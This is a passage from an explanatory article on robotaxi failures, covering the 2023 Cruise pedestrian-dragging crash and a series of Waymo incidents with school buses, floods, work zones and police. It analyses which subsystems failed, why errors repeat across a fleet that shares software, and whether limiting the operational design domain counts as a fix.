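In the most serious case, on 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 6 m. Pulling over is a standard fallback, but here it caused further injury. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep a car stationary after such a crash, but it never resumed driverless service, so the fix was not tested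 there.

### Which part of the system failed?

| Case | Part that the record points to | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction and planning | Why Waymo's tests missed the fault |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Remote help | Why the car asked and why the agent answered no |
| Flood, April 2026 | Planning | How the planner weighs deep water |
| Work zones, Phoenix | Recognition of signs, and operations | Whether the closures were on the cars' maps |
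| Work zones, Bay Area, May 2026 | Recognition, planning or both | Which cause applied to each car |
| Closed lanes, October and November | Unclear | Why the June remedy was not enough |
| Police traffic break | Unclear | Whether the software recognised the manoeuvre |
| Hand signals | Possibly memory of a hidden officer | The cause in Waymo's own words |
| Child in Santa Monica | Under investigation | Whether the speed suited the street |
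| Cruise, 2023 | Recognition of the impact, then planning | Little, after several investigations |

In several of these cases the car detected the flood, stopped for the bus or detected the officer, and still acted wrongly. Better sensors alone would not fix this, because the car failed to determine what the situation required, such as that a stop arm still applies to a car that seems to be in the way.

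It is unclear from the reports whether the faulty parts were learned networks or hand-written rules. The school-bus explanation refers to a feature and a prediction method, but doesn't include how engineers built either. These failures are therefore not evidence for or against learning or optimisation as a method.

### Why errors recur in a fleet with few injury crashes

Waymo's cars can have a low rate of injury crashes on city streets and still break traffic rules repeatedly, because a violation does not always cause a crash. A car that enters an empty closed lane, or passes a school bus when no child is crossing, adds nothing to the crash count. Waymo points out in the school-bus recall that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability protects people, but it also means that an error in how the software handles traffic rules can continue for weeks without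 causing a collision.

A run of harmless violations is weak evidence that such violations are safe. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 times its cars entered closed lanes in October and November, but at 95% confidence the collision risk could still be as high as 24% per entry. Road workers also rely on drivers to keep out of closed lanes, and may be standing where pedestrians would not normally be.

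Waymo told FOX Business that its cars pass through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. Seven entries on 18 May would be fewer than one for every 1,400 zones, so a planner can handle more than 99.9% of work zones correctly and still fail dangerously several times in one evening. The failure rate on freeways was probably much higher, because all seven failures happened there and the 10,000 zones include city streets. Outsiders can't calculate that rate without knowing how many freeway work zones the cars encountered.

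Fleets also repeat mistakes more readily than human drivers do. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next may well get it right, but Waymo's cars share their software, so when one drives between the cones, others arriving in the same conditions are likely to do the same. Five cars did so in one day in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame. Similarly, during the San Francisco power cut, many cars sent staff the same query at once.

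Shared software should also make errors easier to correct, since one update reaches every car, but it is hard to prove that an update works. If a car fails at one stopped school bus in 1,000, then by the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that a fix had lowered the rate. They can simulate many of these encounters, but only the versions that someone has thought of. In the 12 January incident, a person gave a wrong answer, which a simulation of the planner alone would not have included.

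Every release can also introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 update did. The recall counts suggest that the fleet grew by nearly half between late 2025 and November 2026, so there would be more incidents even if the failure rate stayed the same.

### Is narrowing the operational design domain a repair?

As an interim remedy for floods and closed freeway lanes, Waymo limited the conditions in which its cars drive. This is a legitimate safety measure because a Level 4 system has to work only inside its operational design domain (ODD). A company that finds a weakness can take its cars out of danger the same day instead of waiting months for new software.

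Restricting where driverless cars go works better when the car can identify the boundaries of the areas it must avoid. A route planner can reliably avoid freeways because they are fixed on a map, but restrictions based on weather and known trouble spots will miss a flash flood that rises somewhere unexpected. Suspending service across a whole city is more reliable, but it leaves people without transport.

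Some hazards can't be fully avoided by limiting where and when driverless cars operate. A police officer may have to direct traffic at any intersection after a crash or a power cut. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off, and Waymo refused. That restriction would have reduced encounters with stopped buses but not eliminated them, because buses also pick up children on streets far from schools.

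Avoiding freeways also adds risk, because a car that takes surface streets to San Francisco's airport passes more junctions, pedestrians and cyclists. This is probably still a good choice for Waymo, since its injury record on city streets is strong and it has no comparable record on freeways. A company with a weaker record in cities might make its passengers and other road users less safe by doing the same.

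Narrowing the ODD contains a fault but doesn't fix it, because the planner still can't handle the situation if the car encounters it. Waymo's freeway restrictions in April and May were both temporary. After the May restriction, the cars returned with software that the company believed had solved the problem, and the November recall lists no closed-lane entry before 1 October, more than three months later. A first month back on the freeway without a closed-lane entry would therefore be weak evidence that the next fix has worked. California could get better evidence before lifting the ban by asking how many freeway work zones supervised test cars had passed with the new software, and how often a safety driver had to keep them out of a closed lane.
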